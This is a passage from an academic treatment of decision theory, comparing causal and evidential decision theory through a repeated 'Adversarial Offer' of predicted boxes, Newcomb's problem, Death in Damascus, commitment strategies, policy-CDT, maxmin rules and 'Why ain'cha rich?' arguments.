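Arntzenius has a different objection. He shows under mild assumptions that every decision has an equilibrium, but his proof requires the predictor's behavior to change smoothly with the agent's credences. A seller who fills the boxes for a buyer who is certain of his choice, but empties them for one who is almost certain, violates this condition. Arntzenius argues that no physical device could work this way, because the laws of our world are plausibly continuous.

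A seller can penalize randomizing without any such jump. Suppose she runs two accurate simulations of the buyer's procedure. If the simulated choices differ, she leaves both boxes empty, and if they agree, she fills the boxes according to the shared choice. Let s be the probability that the buyer refuses, and let him take each box with probability q = (1 − s)/2. B1 is then full with probability s² + q². Buying and refusing look equally good to him only if this equals 1/3, which gives s ≈ 0.53. The only ratifiable plan is therefore to refuse about 53% of the time and take each box about 24% of the time, and it breaks even. On average, the seller gains nothing from a ratificationist who can randomize, but she eliminates the $500 he would otherwise have made.

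### When the coin costs money

Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) argues against CDT using a case in which you can pay to randomize your choice. You must be in either Aleppo or Damascus tomorrow, and Death is waiting in the one he predicted you would choose. For a small fee, a merchant will choose your city by tossing a coin that Death can't predict. Paying improves your chance of survival from almost nothing to one half, but CDT never recommends it. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* proves this. If survival is worth 10 and p is your probability that Death is in Aleppo, then going to Aleppo is worth 10(1 − p) and staying in Damascus is worth 10p. One of these is always at least 5, while the coin is worth 5 minus the fee.

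In his reply, Schwarz points out that much depends on whether Death can also predict how your indecision would end. If d is the fee, the average results are as follows:

| What Death can predict | Staying undecided | Following EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the indecision | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the indecision | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's objection depends on the third row. Schwarz argues that no state is stable there, so CDT does not recommend indecision, although he concedes that it is awkward for CDT to recommend nothing. He adds that paying is less obviously right if the fee is large. Suppose the merchant demands your arms as the fee. Once you are confident that you will pay, you no longer expect Death to have foreseen where you will be, so walking to Aleppo offers the same even chance of survival without losing your arms.

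Lu questions the setup instead. If Death can foresee every deliberate choice but not a coin toss, we need an explanation of how he predicts, and Lu doubts that paying would still seem intuitively right once we had one. This worry applies less to the seller of boxes. She is wrong a quarter of the time even about deliberate choices, and she can guess people's habits without being able to predict coin tosses.

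If each toss costs the buyer 10 cents, an evidentialist pays for it every round and gains at least 40 cents per round on average, or $400 over a thousand rounds. The causal buyer picks a box himself instead of paying for the toss, and loses an average of $250 over the same thousand rounds if the seller predicts his picks correctly three times in four.

### Committing before a fresh prediction

A buyer who cannot randomize might try to commit to a choice in advance. Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss commitment only for Newcomb's problem and for a single sale of boxes, but the terms of their offer also determine what a causal agent should do over many rounds, which depends on when the seller makes the predictions.

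If the seller inspects the buyer shortly before each round, his disposition influences what she puts in the boxes. He expects to lose 25 cents a round if he remains disposed to buy, and nothing if he becomes disposed to refuse. Under CDT, he should therefore become a refuser before the next inspection, and should be willing to pay up to 25 cents a round for the change. If today's inspection is already over, he should buy today and change tonight. His expected total for a thousand rounds is then −$0.25 instead of −$250.

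Resolving to refuse isn't enough. If the buyer sincerely intends to refuse when he is inspected, both boxes are probably full afterward, and CDT values a purchase at $1.625. He would then break his resolution, and a good inspection would reveal this in advance. He needs a contract with a penalty, a friend who holds his wallet, or, if he is a computer program, the ability to rewrite his own code.

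CDT gives the agent a reason to change only how he responds to predictions made after the change, since only those can depend on it, so self-modification would not turn him into an evidentialist. A seller who predicted his choice before the change could still sell him a box, because CDT gave him no reason to make his modified self refuse it.

### Committing after the boxes are sealed

When all the boxes are already in the warehouse, making a commitment is like writing a list of purchases outside its door. Even if the buyer can only commit to the same box every day, the better of the two commitments is worth an average of at least $0.50 a round according to CDT. That is more than a commitment to refuse is worth, so a buyer who follows CDT again commits to buying and can expect to lose money in the long run.

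What he does also depends on which commitments he can make. Suppose the only contract available forbids him to buy any boxes. He predicts that without it he will buy a box each day and lose $250 in total, so he signs, and would pay almost $250 to do so. If someone then offers him a second contract that obliges him to buy B1 every day, and he thinks each box is equally likely to be full, he prefers the second. He values the commitment to refuse only as protection against his future choices, whereas he evaluates a choice he makes now causally, and therefore favorably, even if it covers the next thousand days.

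### Playing against the record

With play-based predictions, every choice can affect the contents of later boxes, and CDT counts those effects. Suppose the seller always expects the buyer to repeat his last choice. If he alternates between B1 and B2, he finds $3 in every box he buys after the first round and gains $2 a round at her expense. Her accuracy drops from 0.75 to zero, so the terms of the Adversarial Offer no longer hold, and he has escaped it without refusing or committing to anything.

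To keep those terms true, the seller needs a prediction method that the buyer cannot outguess. If she still predicts 75% of his purchases correctly whatever he did in earlier rounds, he has no reason to refuse an offer for the sake of later rounds, and his expected loss is again $250.

A third seller falls between these two. She predicts purchases with accuracy 0.75 but expects every refusal to be followed by another refusal. Suppose two rounds remain and the buyer has just made a purchase. If he is at the balance, he expects to gain $0.50 by buying now. If he refuses, the seller will fill both boxes for the last round, which raises his expected gain from the last purchase from −$0.25 to $2. So he refuses now and buys in the last round. This plan works even if he knows which round is last, because the seller follows her rule mechanically.

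A known last round would spoil the agent's plan to refuse if the seller reasons about him. She knows that he will buy in that round, whatever he did the day before, because he has no later boxes to think of. If her last prediction ignores what he did the day before, he gains nothing by refusing in the round before the last, so he buys then too. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, extends to the first round. If neither of them knows when the run will end, the reasoning has no last round to start from. This is one reason an indefinite run can favor restraint when a run of known length does not, as Schmidt-Petri's treatment of Newcomb's problem as a game also suggests.

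### Paying to avoid one's own choice

In the opt-out case, a causal agent paid 20 cents on Monday to avoid facing the boxes on Tuesday. If the seller makes this offer every evening for a thousand days, he accepts every time and loses exactly $200. She gives up $50 of her expected profit in return for a sure profit without opening any boxes.

He pays to avoid his own future choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that someone who was an evidentialist on Monday would also pay if he knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday. They also explain why the seller makes the second offer before the sale. If she sold him a box and then let him undo the purchase for a small fee, he might foresee that he would pay the fee, and so not buy the box.

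A causalist might compare this with Newcomb's problem, where CDT's advice also changes once the predictor has scanned the agent. That change has an obvious cause, because the scan ends the agent's influence over the money. Nothing similar happens between Monday and Tuesday. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, so the buyer can't influence it on either day, and he learns nothing new about the boxes. The only change is that on Tuesday he has to make a choice that was still in the future on Monday.

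Schwarz thinks paying the 20 cents is sensible for a buyer who expects to do something stupid, but he doesn't accept that CDT would license the purchase. He therefore attributes the loss to the lapse the buyer expects. If we accept his version of CDT, this answers the charge that the theory recommends a sure loss, because buying is never a stable choice under that version when the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision will end.

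### Following the policy one would have chosen

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's modified theory, policy-CDT, the agent acts on Tuesday according to the policy he would have chosen on Monday, which removes the conflict between the two days. On Monday he compares four policies: pay to opt out, buy B1, buy B2, or decline everything. Declining everything leaves him 20 cents better off than opting out, whatever the boxes contain, so he never pays the fee.

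Over a thousand rounds, the outcome depends on where we put the earlier standpoint. In the warehouse example, the agent refuses every day if the standpoint comes before any prediction, but buys a box every day if it comes after the seller has sealed the boxes. If the seller makes a new prediction each round and the standpoint falls just after the first inspection, the agent buys once and then refuses 999 times. The standpoint's position can be arbitrary, since a trivial decision before the first prediction is enough to move it, as in the peppermint example.

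It is also unclear whose earlier decisions count. In another version of the opt-out case, the buyer's wife receives Monday's offer. The couple share a bank account, beliefs and a decision theory. If that theory is ordinary CDT, she pays the 20 cents to keep her husband away from the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't see how policy-CDT should apply here. On Tuesday the husband has no earlier decision of his own to consider, but the household loses as much money as before.

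### Choosing by the worst case

The last remedy drops the assumption that the buyer has a single probability for each box. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that he might hold a set of probability distributions, including one on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 is. Under the maxmin rule, he values each act by the distribution that is worst for it, then picks the act with the highest value. If the worst distribution for each box gives it a 25% chance of being full, each purchase is worth −$0.25. Refusing is worth $0 on every distribution, so he refuses, and his total stays at zero however many rounds he faces.

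In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because on every distribution in his set this earns $1,000 more than taking one. The rule is therefore consistent with the principle that made CDT attractive, which is that an agent should not pass up an act that does better whatever is already in the boxes. It also gives him a positive reason to toss a coin, which CDT could not do. An unpredictable toss is worth at least $0.50 on every distribution that leaves at least one box full, so he strictly prefers tossing to refusing. If he suspects that the seller empties both boxes for people who toss, the worst case for tossing drops toward −$1 and he refuses again.

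The rule turns down good offers as well as bad ones. B1 and B2 are roughly complementary bets, since whenever one is empty the other is full. Some theorists hold that a rational agent should always accept one of two such bets on terms this generous. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite Bradley, who argues that an agent with imprecise probabilities need not. But suppose a stranger who has made no prediction puts $3 in one of the boxes without hinting which. A maxmin buyer with the same set of distributions refuses this offer too if he can't flip a coin to choose a box, and so passes up an average of 50 cents a round.

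A further problem arises if the seller opens both boxes after every round. A buyer who always refuses will see each box full at least three quarters of the time. If he narrows his set of distributions to fit this record, soon every distribution left will make buying look profitable, and he will buy. A record of regular purchases, half of B1 and half of B2, would not stop him either, since each box would be full in about half of all rounds. To go on refusing, he must keep, for each box, at least one distribution that gives it less than a one in three chance of being full. He could do this by always including the beliefs he would have just after buying that box. Each purchase would then have a worst-case expected value of −$0.25 however long the record grows, but this method uses the conditional probabilities that CDT excludes.

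## The view that the agent keeps losing and still chooses rationally

A causal decision theorist can also keep his rule and accept the loss. He grants that the buyer will probably be about $250 poorer after a thousand rounds and could have kept the money by refusing every offer, but he denies that this makes the purchases irrational. His defense comes from Newcomb's problem, where causalists have had to explain since the 1970s why people who follow their advice end up poorer.

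### Riches reserved for the irrational

One-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart. Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answers that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. Their opaque boxes were already empty, so taking only one box would have left them with nothing. He repeats the conclusion of the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper that if a good predictor richly rewards people she expects to be irrational, irrational people will be rich. Lewis prefers to say that she "pre-rewards" them, because the irrational choice doesn't cause the reward. James Joyce gave a similar reply in 1999, which Oesterheld and Conitzer summarize as saying that CDT, unlike EDT, makes the best of the situation, given whatever is in the box.

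Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, makes the same point without a predictor. An observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judges that the agent has blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and green-eyed Green takes both. Blue becomes far richer, but he leaves $1,000 behind each month, and nobody would credit his fortune to good decisions. Wells thinks that a predictor who scans brains similarly rewards a brain feature that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack.

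Wells still accepts average results as evidence about rationality when the agents had equal opportunities. In another of his examples, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. Every month, Dudley pays $3,000 for the box and Watson takes it for free. Dudley loses an average of $2,000 a month, while Watson gains $1,000. Both face the same odds, so Dudley does worse only because of his choices.

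The reply can cover cases in which the causal agent is harmed, as well as cases in which he merely earns less. In a short play, Elga (2020), in *Newcomb University*, a Professor Causey keeps putting his finger into special electrical outlets. Each outlet scans his brain as he approaches, predicts whether he will touch it, and then selects one of two programs:

| | Outlet predicted a touch | Outlet predicted no touch |
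|---|---|---|
| Touch it | Ordinary shock | Pleasant melody |
| Leave it alone | Worse shock | Nothing |

The outlets predict so accurately that nobody has ever heard the melody. Causey touches them and gets a shock every time, while visitors who leave them alone are unharmed. He knows this will continue, and to an observer he looks as foolish as the man who buys a box every day. But once an outlet has predicted that he will touch it, not touching it would give him a worse shock. He can say that he never had the chance to go unharmed, and that he took the milder of the two shocks available.

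### When two people face the same choice

To judge whether two people had equal opportunities, we need to know when they faced the same choice. Schwarz requires the relevant facts outside their control to be the same, whereas Ahmed requires the two people to have the same information.

Schwarz supports his standard by imagining a dinner for decision theorists. The host offers a five-star menu to guests who have endorsed CDT, and a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread to guests who have endorsed EDT. The CDT guests eat better, but this is no evidence for CDT. Schwarz thinks Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way, because a one-boxer usually chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and a two-boxer between nothing and $1,000.

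Ahmed can agree about the dinner if the guests have read their menus, since they then have different information. In Newcomb's problem nobody can see into the opaque box, so he thinks one-boxers and two-boxers do face the same choice.

Weatherson points out a difficulty for this standard. A causalist who knows he will take both boxes expects the opaque box to be empty, while an evidentialist who knows he will take only that box expects it to be full, so their beliefs differ before either of them acts. Similarly, in the repeated offer, a man who always buys expects one of today's boxes to be empty, and a man who always refuses expects both to be full. If such differences count as differences in information, grouping people by their information will also separate buyers from refusers.

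Schwarz mainly objects that Ahmed assumes what he wants to prove. Ahmed judges a decision rule by its foreseeable payoff, which he calculates with conditional probabilities, and this amounts to checking whether the rule agrees with EDT. Schwarz admits that he has no neutral argument for his own standard either, so he concludes that "Why ain'cha rich?" arguments always beg the question when people use them to decide between theories.

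### Applying the reply to the boxes

A defender of the losing buyer can point out that at least one box is full in every round. In each of the thousand rounds, buying a full box would therefore have gained him $2, more than he could have gained by refusing. CDT recommended buying, and buying one of the boxes was always his best option. If he made a mistake, it was in choosing which box to buy, and he had no way of knowing which one was full.

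Suppose the agent has a friend who wants him to make money and has looked into both boxes. She would always advise taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and buying a box from the seller. A character in Elga's play makes a similar argument, asking a professor who follows EDT to respect the wishes of someone who shares her goals and knows more than she does.

But the friend's advice supports this defense less than it seems to. If we ask her only whether he should buy the box he has chosen or refuse, she will tell him to refuse in about 750 of the thousand rounds, because that box is empty. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is better whatever the predictor has done, but buying B1 or B2 is better than refusing only if the predictor has put money in it.

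Critics can therefore reply that refusing was open to the same buyer, facing the same boxes. The difference shows up when we compare what a causal agent gets after a correct prediction with what he would have got by acting otherwise:

| Problem | What the causal agent gets | What he would otherwise have got |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000 | $0 |
| Elga's outlets | Ordinary shock | Worse shock |
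| Adversarial Offer | −$1 | $0 by refusing, or $2 from the other box |

The buyer has worse opportunities than someone who always refuses, who usually faces two full boxes. This would explain why the buyer earned less than someone who could choose between two full boxes, but not why he finishes below zero, since he could have had $0 in every round by refusing, whatever the seller had predicted.

We can test this by meeting Schwarz's demand and giving buyers and refusers the same boxes. Consider only the rounds in which the seller predicted B1, so that B1 is empty and B2 is full. Suppose that buyers take the two boxes equally often, and that when the seller is wrong about a buyer, she has named the other box. Then three quarters of the buyers in these rounds took B1 and lost $1, and a quarter took B2 and gained $2. Their average result is

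0.75 × (−$1) + 0.25 × $2 = −$0.25.

Refusers whom the seller wrongly expected to take B1 faced the same boxes as buyers for whom she made that prediction, and the refusers lost nothing. The same holds when she predicted B2. Buyers therefore still come out behind refusers when both are sorted by the contents of B1 and B2, whereas in Newcomb's problem, sorting people by the contents of the opaque box puts two-boxers $1,000 ahead in both groups.

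A causalist may object that the term "buyers" groups together people who did two different things, and that those who took B2 did better than anyone else. That is true, but it gives a buyer no usable advice, because the seller would predict a planned switch to the other box as accurately as any other purchase. No rule available to the buyer predictably collects the $2, whereas two-boxing in Newcomb's problem predictably collects the extra $1,000.

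### Looking for a fair long run

In Gallow's dialogue, Erica, the one-boxer, judges a choice by how much people who make it earn on average. Chloe, the causalist two-boxer, could deny that rational choice has anything to do with the money one can expect, but she finds that too drastic. Instead, she wants to compare the two of them when they have the same opportunities.

Let K be a possible state of the things an agent can't affect, such as the contents of the boxes, and let V(AK) be what act A pays in that state. Chloe defines

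CER(B | A) = Σ Pr(K | A) · V(BK),

where the sum covers every possible K. This is what act B would earn, on average, in the long run that an agent expects to face when she chooses A. The corresponding figure for the act she does choose is

CER(A | A) = Σ Pr(K | A) · V(AK),

which is the expected return that Erica uses. Erica compares what each of them earns in her own long run, whereas Chloe compares two acts within the same long run. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, two-boxing earns $101,000 in Chloe's long run and one-boxing would earn $100,000. In Erica's, one-boxing earns $900,000 and two-boxing would earn $901,000.

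Chloe first proposes that a choice between two acts is irrational if the other act would do better in the chooser's own long run. This supports two-boxing, but Erica tests it on the two-door game described earlier, where the predictor is right 80% of the time. If Chloe opens the black door, she expects that in her long run it would earn $20 on average and the white door would earn $80. If she opens the white door, the figures are swapped, so her proposal makes both choices irrational. It would also make every option irrational for the customer in the Adversarial Offer, since none of his options is ratifiable.

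Chloe then decides to judge strategies instead of acts. A strategy may assign a probability to each act, and it is irrational if another strategy would do better in the long run that someone following the first would expect. Opening each door half the time appears to pass this test, since every strategy seems to be worth $50 in the long run that Chloe would then expect. But as we saw, she will average only $20.

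Correcting the figure exposes a deeper problem, which is that Chloe has been comparing a predictable player with an unpredictable one. She wants to know how other strategies would do with the money behind each door half the time. But someone who always opened the black door in that long run would find the money half the time, so the predictor would be right about that player only half the time.

The same problem affects some figures in the buyer's thousand-round record. With the boxes filled as they were, buying B1 every day would have earned him $500, but only if the seller predicted a steady buyer of B1 correctly in just half the rounds. If she predicts steady buyers as well as she predicts him, that plan also loses $250. The problem doesn't affect the $0 for refusing, since that result is the same however well she predicts it.

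Chloe's third proposal removes the mismatch by treating every strategy as unpredictable, including her own. Erica answers with two envelopes. Envelope Y contains $20 for certain. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y, and nothing if she expected the player to take X. She is right 90% of the time. Chloe finds the two equally attractive when she is 7/8 likely to take X, since X then contains the money 20% of the time. If her choices had no connection with the contents, every strategy would average $20 in that long run. But they do have a connection, and she actually averages

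7/8 × $10 + 1/8 × $20 = $11.25,

while Erica takes Y every time and gets $20. Chloe would like to say that she did as well as anyone could have in her own long run. She can't, because Y contained $20 there too. She admits that her earnings in an imaginary run where nobody can predict her say nothing about how to choose in a run where somebody can.

### Wealth created and wealth held

Chloe finally stops looking for one long run in which to compare everyone. She lets each person's results come from her own long run, but counts only what the person's choices add to or take from the money available. Her measure of the money an act squanders is

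CL(A) = CER(not-A | A) − CER(A | A),

which is how much more the alternative would have earned in the long run one expects when choosing A. A negative figure means that the choice has created wealth. An act is irrational if its alternative has a lower figure.

| Choice | Average earned | Average the alternative would earn | Squandered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $900,000 | $901,000 | $1,000 |
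| Take both boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 | −$1,000 |
| Open either door | $20 | $80 | $60 |
| Take envelope X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Take envelope Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

By Chloe's standard, two-boxing is now rational. So is opening either door, because everyone in the door game squanders $60 on average and she doesn't count unavoidable waste against a choice. She also accepts that she must take envelope X, although she will average $10 while Erica averages $20. She says that rationality shows in the wealth people create over the long run, not in the wealth they end up with, so rational people can be poor because of their circumstances.

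Erica asks why they can't judge the choices by how much each person's fortune grows. Chloe replies with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor pays any million into the agent's bank account the day before the choice. The one-boxer's fortune doesn't change when she leaves the $1,000 behind, and the two-boxer's grows by $1,000. Paying a day earlier shouldn't affect who chose well, so Chloe compares each fortune with what it would have been under the other choice. Erica still thinks that leaving the thousand behind earns her credit for the million, because it is evidence that the million is there, and they part without settling the disagreement.

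The dialogue applies Chloe's final rule only to choices between two acts, and mentions that Gallow's own theory for three or more is slightly different. It therefore doesn't directly settle what to choose in the full Adversarial Offer, but the envelope game is very close to that offer. Suppose the player has $20 and the predictor offers to sell him X for that amount. Keeping the money replaces choosing Y, and buying X loses him $10 on average. The differences between the two acts are the same as before, so under Chloe's rule he should buy.

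We can do the same calculation with the seller's usual figures by taking away B2. She now offers B1 alone for $1, and puts $3 in it if she predicts a refusal. She is right with probability 0.75 whatever he does. If he buys, he averages −$0.25 where refusing would have given him $0. If he refuses, he gets $0 where buying would have averaged $1.25. Hence

CL(buy) = $0 − (−$0.25) = $0.25,

CL(refuse) = $1.25 − $0 = $1.25.

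The rule requires him to buy because buying squanders less, and after a thousand rounds he can expect to have lost $250. Unlike two-boxing, which created wealth, each purchase destroys an average of 25 cents compared with refusing. Chloe defends the purchases on the grounds that refusing would have wasted more. The rule still requires buying if the seller never errs, since buying then squanders $1 and refusing squanders $2. He would therefore pay a dollar for a box that he will be certain is empty as soon as he has decided to buy it.

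Once B2 is available again, the result depends on how we extend the rule. If we compare refusing with buying one box at a time, buying still squanders less. If we measure each option against its best alternative, buying B1 squanders $1.50, because B2 would have averaged a gain of $1.25, and refusing squanders $1.625. This small margin assumes that whenever the seller is wrong about a buyer, she predicted they would buy the other box. If more than a sixth of those mistakes are predictions of refusal instead, the other box is full often enough that this version of the rule recommends refusing.

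Chloe's approach treats a dollar paid to the seller and a dollar left in an unopened box as equally wasted. Whether the buyer loses money or only earns less depends on his other income, so Chloe can treat the two alike even if a voluntary loss seems special. If somebody gave him a dollar every morning and he made the same choices, he would finish each day 75 cents richer on average, while someone who refused the box would finish a dollar richer. He would still have 25 cents less on average than if he had refused. Critics should base their case on that difference rather than on his losing money overall.

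### A thousand separate selves

Another defense accepts that the agent does badly over the whole run but holds that each choice is rational. Schwarz discusses a case of Gallow's in which an agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one in the cycle. A reliable predictor has foreseen which box he will end up with and has put $0 in that box, $100 in the next and a loss of $100 in the remaining one.

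Suppose he has taken A. If he is going to exchange it for B, he expects a loss of $100 in A and $0 in B, so the exchange looks worth the $60 fee. If he is going to keep A, he expects $0 in A and $100 in B, so the exchange again looks worth the fee. CDT therefore recommends exchanging either way. He probably ends up $60 poorer, while an evidentialist keeps his box and breaks even. Gallow argues that a person's successive stages are like separate agents, who can each choose rationally and still bring the group to ruin, as when herders who each add an animal to a common pasture destroy the grass.

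Schwarz replies that this cannot happen among agents who care only about the same total. Both stages of this agent want to maximize his final sum, so they have no conflict of interest. Schwarz thinks the explanation is closer to the one for Newcomb's problem. The predictor leaves the causal agent with a box containing a $100 loss, which he can best avoid by paying $60, and leaves the evidentialist with a box containing $0.

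The comparison with a pasture suits the repeated Adversarial Offer even less well. The buyer cares about the same overall total on every day of the run. If the seller sealed all the predictions in advance, buying in round 600 doesn't reduce the buyer's payoff in any other round, so the harm comes from the individual purchases rather than from how they combine. A defender of CDT therefore has to justify the individual purchases.

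### Whether the argument ends in deadlock

Lewis thought that his reply would not persuade a one-boxer, but he wanted to know whether everyone could at least agree that a good predictor can reward irrationality. He imagined a predictor who announces that she will leave the million for people she expects to be irrational by EDT's standard. If one-boxing were irrational, she would leave the million for one-boxers, and EDT would recommend one-boxing. The same goes for two-boxing. If neither act were irrational, she would never leave the million, and EDT would prefer two-boxing for the extra $1,000. Each case leads to a contradiction, so there can be no such predictor.

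An evidentialist can therefore consistently deny that anyone could foreseeably reward irrationality, and Lewis calls the result a standoff. Schwarz says in *Poor one-boxers* that a reversed problem favoring two-boxers would be nice for his side to have, but is hard to construct.

*Richness and Rationality* (Bales 2018) suggests that a comparison of people's earnings reflects the rationality of their decisions only if their circumstances are the same apart from those decisions and whatever the decisions affect. In Bales's example, people with black hair receive $1,000,000 for pressing a button marked "black," and people with blonde hair receive $100 for pressing one marked "blonde." Pressing the other button pays nothing. If 99% of each group press the button that matches their hair, those who press "black" average $990,000 and those who press "blonde" average $99, but the blondes who pressed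 "blonde" did nothing irrational.

Both sides can accept this condition because each understands "make a difference" in its own way. Causalists think a decision makes a difference only to what it causes, while many opponents of CDT think it also makes a difference to what it is evidence for. Comparing one-boxers with two-boxers is fair only on the evidential reading, because taking one box is evidence that the million is there but doesn't cause it to be there. Critics must therefore reject the causal reading, and with it CDT, before they can use the comparison. Bales objects equally to a causalist who argues that rational choice depends on making a difference and then assumes that this means causing one.

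The philosophers Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden describe a case in which an infallible predictor fills three crates according to which one she expects the agent to choose. They argue that a causal agent will reason his way to crate C and find nothing, whereas people who choose A get $1,000,000. All three crates are empty for someone who chooses C, so even on the causal reading his choice does no better than A would have done. Hare and Hedden conclude that there is no stalemate between the causal and evidential readings, because only the evidential comparison favors either choice. Bales answers that a tie on the causal comparison gives a causalist no reason to think he chose badly, so a critic who wants to show that he did still has to reject the causal reading.

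The Adversarial Offer is a harder case for the causalist. Even when buyers and refusers face the same boxes, buyers lose an average of 25 cents and refusers lose nothing. The evidential comparison gives the same figures. A critic can therefore accept the causal reading of Bales's condition and still find that buyers do worse.

That does not yet prove the buyers irrational, since Bales's condition is necessary for a telling comparison but may not be sufficient. The causalist can say that buyers do worse only because the box a person takes tends to be the empty one. The buyer knows about this tendency, but it doesn't affect what is in either box, and under CDT he should set it aside while he chooses. A critic who insists that he should use it is again asking him to treat his choice as evidence.

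The causalist still has to explain why buying day after day seems so foolish. Elga thinks both sides of the debate must explain the intuitions that go against them. A defender of Professor Causey can say that the special outlets look like ordinary ones, so we judge him as if he were touching an ordinary outlet. A defender of the buyer might say that the offer reminds us of a swindle in which the seller empties whichever box the customer picks. Elga notes that opponents could reply that touching an ordinary outlet is silly because people who do it usually get shocks and people who don't are usually unharmed, which is also true of the special outlets. Critics of the buyer can likewise say that people avoid a swindler because his customers lose money and those who walk past keep theirs, and that this seller's customers fare no better.

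## Whether rival theories also lose over many rounds

Causalists can answer the long-run argument by finding a repeated game in which their critics lose money. If every theory's followers lose in some such game, a near-certain loss over many rounds cannot by itself refute CDT. Evidentialists are the obvious target, because EDT refuses the boxes and so looks best in the Adversarial Offer. Philosophers have devised several games in which evidentialists do worse than at least some of their rivals. To compare these games with the Adversarial Offer, we need to know whether the agent loses money or only earns less than someone else, whether she could have refused at no cost, and whether she foresees the loss when she chooses.

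### Games that reward a theory's followers

Suppose a rich eccentric pays $10 a day to everyone who follows CDT and nothing to anyone else. After a thousand days, evidentialists will be $10,000 poorer than causalists, whatever they do. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that someone can do this to the followers of any theory, but they point out that it gives no general way to make a person lose money voluntarily. If the eccentric fines evidentialists $10 for taking part, but anyone may stay away for free, an evidentialist who knows the rules will stay away. To take her money, he needs an offer that she should accept by her own theory. The seller of the boxes can make the causal buyer such an offer without rewarding or punishing him for his theory.

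Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes also leaves evidentialists poorer than some rivals. In the *No Regrets* version, box B holds $1, and box A holds $10 only if the predictor expects the agent to take A alone after seeing what is in both. Evidentialists and causalists both take everything they can see, so they find A empty and leave with $1. People who would leave the dollar find $10 in A. Arntzenius calls these people insane and doesn't think their money shows otherwise. Nobody loses money in this game, and an evidentialist who refused to play would only miss out on $1.

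An evidentialist will even pay to avoid seeing the money. Wells describes a Newcomb's problem with the usual sums in which the agent can look inside the opaque box for free or pay to choose without looking. If the predictor is 90% reliable, an evidentialist expects $900,000 if she doesn't look and $101,000 if she does, since she would then take both boxes. She will therefore pay up to $799,000 not to look. For any smaller fee, she still ends up richer on average than a causalist, though paying it looks strange. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis that EDT recommends an irrational policy of managing the news, but they deny that Newcomb's problem itself shows this.

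### Yankees v. Red Sox

Arntzenius also describes a game in which the evidentialist does lose money. Mary has to bet on each of a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. She is sure that the Yankees will win 90% of them, and she must choose one of two bets each time:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

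With no further information, betting on the Yankees is worth

0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = +$0.70,

and betting on the Red Sox is worth −$0.70. But before each bet, a perfect predictor of both her choices and the results tells Mary whether her bet will win or lose. If she hears that it will win, she expects $1 from backing the Yankees and $2 from backing the Red Sox. If she hears that it will lose, she expects to lose $2 on the Yankees or $1 on the Red Sox. EDT therefore recommends the Red Sox whatever she hears. They still win only one game in ten, so she loses an average of 70 cents a game. After a hundred games her chance of being ahead is less than one in a billion, and after a thousand she can expect to be down $700.

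A causalist who has no opinion about which bet he will make learns nothing about which team will win from the announcement. He keeps betting on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents a game.

*Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’* makes two objections. The first is that the example is subtly incoherent, for reasons that Ahmed and Price draw from the philosopher Michael Dummett's work on belief in backward causation. If Mary is certain she will win her bet and still thinks she can choose either team, then her choice seems to settle who wins the game. The second is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong group of acts. As Schwarz explains the reply, what counts is what an agent can foresee from her own evidence when she chooses. Among people who hear that they will win, those who back the Red Sox make a dollar more than those who back the Yankees. Among people who hear that they will lose,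 Red Sox backers lose a dollar less than Yankees backers.

The causalist is richer because he hears good news in 90% of games, while Mary hears it in only 10%. She can therefore reply, as the two-boxer does, that her rival had better opportunities. However, the payoffs depend only on who wins the game, which neither bettor can affect. If we sort the bets by the result of the game, both bettors faced the same results in the same proportions, and Mary backed the wrong team in 90% of games.

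Schwarz grants that Mary does not foreseeably do worse in Ahmed's sense of "foreseeable," but thinks this sense already assumes EDT. He adds that the original argument from riches didn't seem to need such a definition, because it relied on seeing who ends up with the money. If a long record of poor two-boxers is evidence against CDT, a long record of poor Red Sox backers should be evidence against EDT.

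A critic of the box buyer who relies on the record alone has to explain Mary's $700. If she instead sorts people by their information, as Ahmed does, she can excuse Mary and still condemn the buyer, but she then depends on a standard that causalists reject.

The causalist's gain of 70 cents also relies on an assumption, which Arntzenius acknowledges, that the causalist doesn't know he follows CDT and has no beliefs about his own next bet. Wells drops this assumption and considers a causalist who hears that he will lose. If he is confident that he will back the Yankees, he must conclude that the Red Sox will win, so he prefers to back the Red Sox. But if he becomes confident that he will do that, he must conclude that the Yankees will win, and he wants to switch again. CDT recommends the Yankees only while he thinks their chance of winning is more than two in three, and he can't think that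 once he is sure he will back them and lose.

Wells also considers letting the bettor pay a small fee before the series to silence the predictor. An evidentialist pays, bets on the Yankees every time and averages 70 cents a game. A causalist who understands his own instability pays too. Neither then ends up richer than the other, so neither side has to explain why its rival does better.

### If the bettor may decline

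Mary has to make one of the two bets, and her loss depends on this. Suppose she may instead decline any game for nothing, and the predictor tells her whether the bet she would make, if she made one, would win. When she hears that it would lose, EDT tells her to decline. When she hears that it would win, she backs the Red Sox and gains $2. This happens in one game out of ten, so she now gains an average of 20 cents a game:

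| Plan | Average per game |
|---|---|
| Back the Red Sox every time | −$0.70 |
| Back the Red Sox, but decline after bad news | +$0.20 |
| Back the Yankees every time | +$0.70 |
| Back the Yankees, but decline after bad news | +$0.90 |

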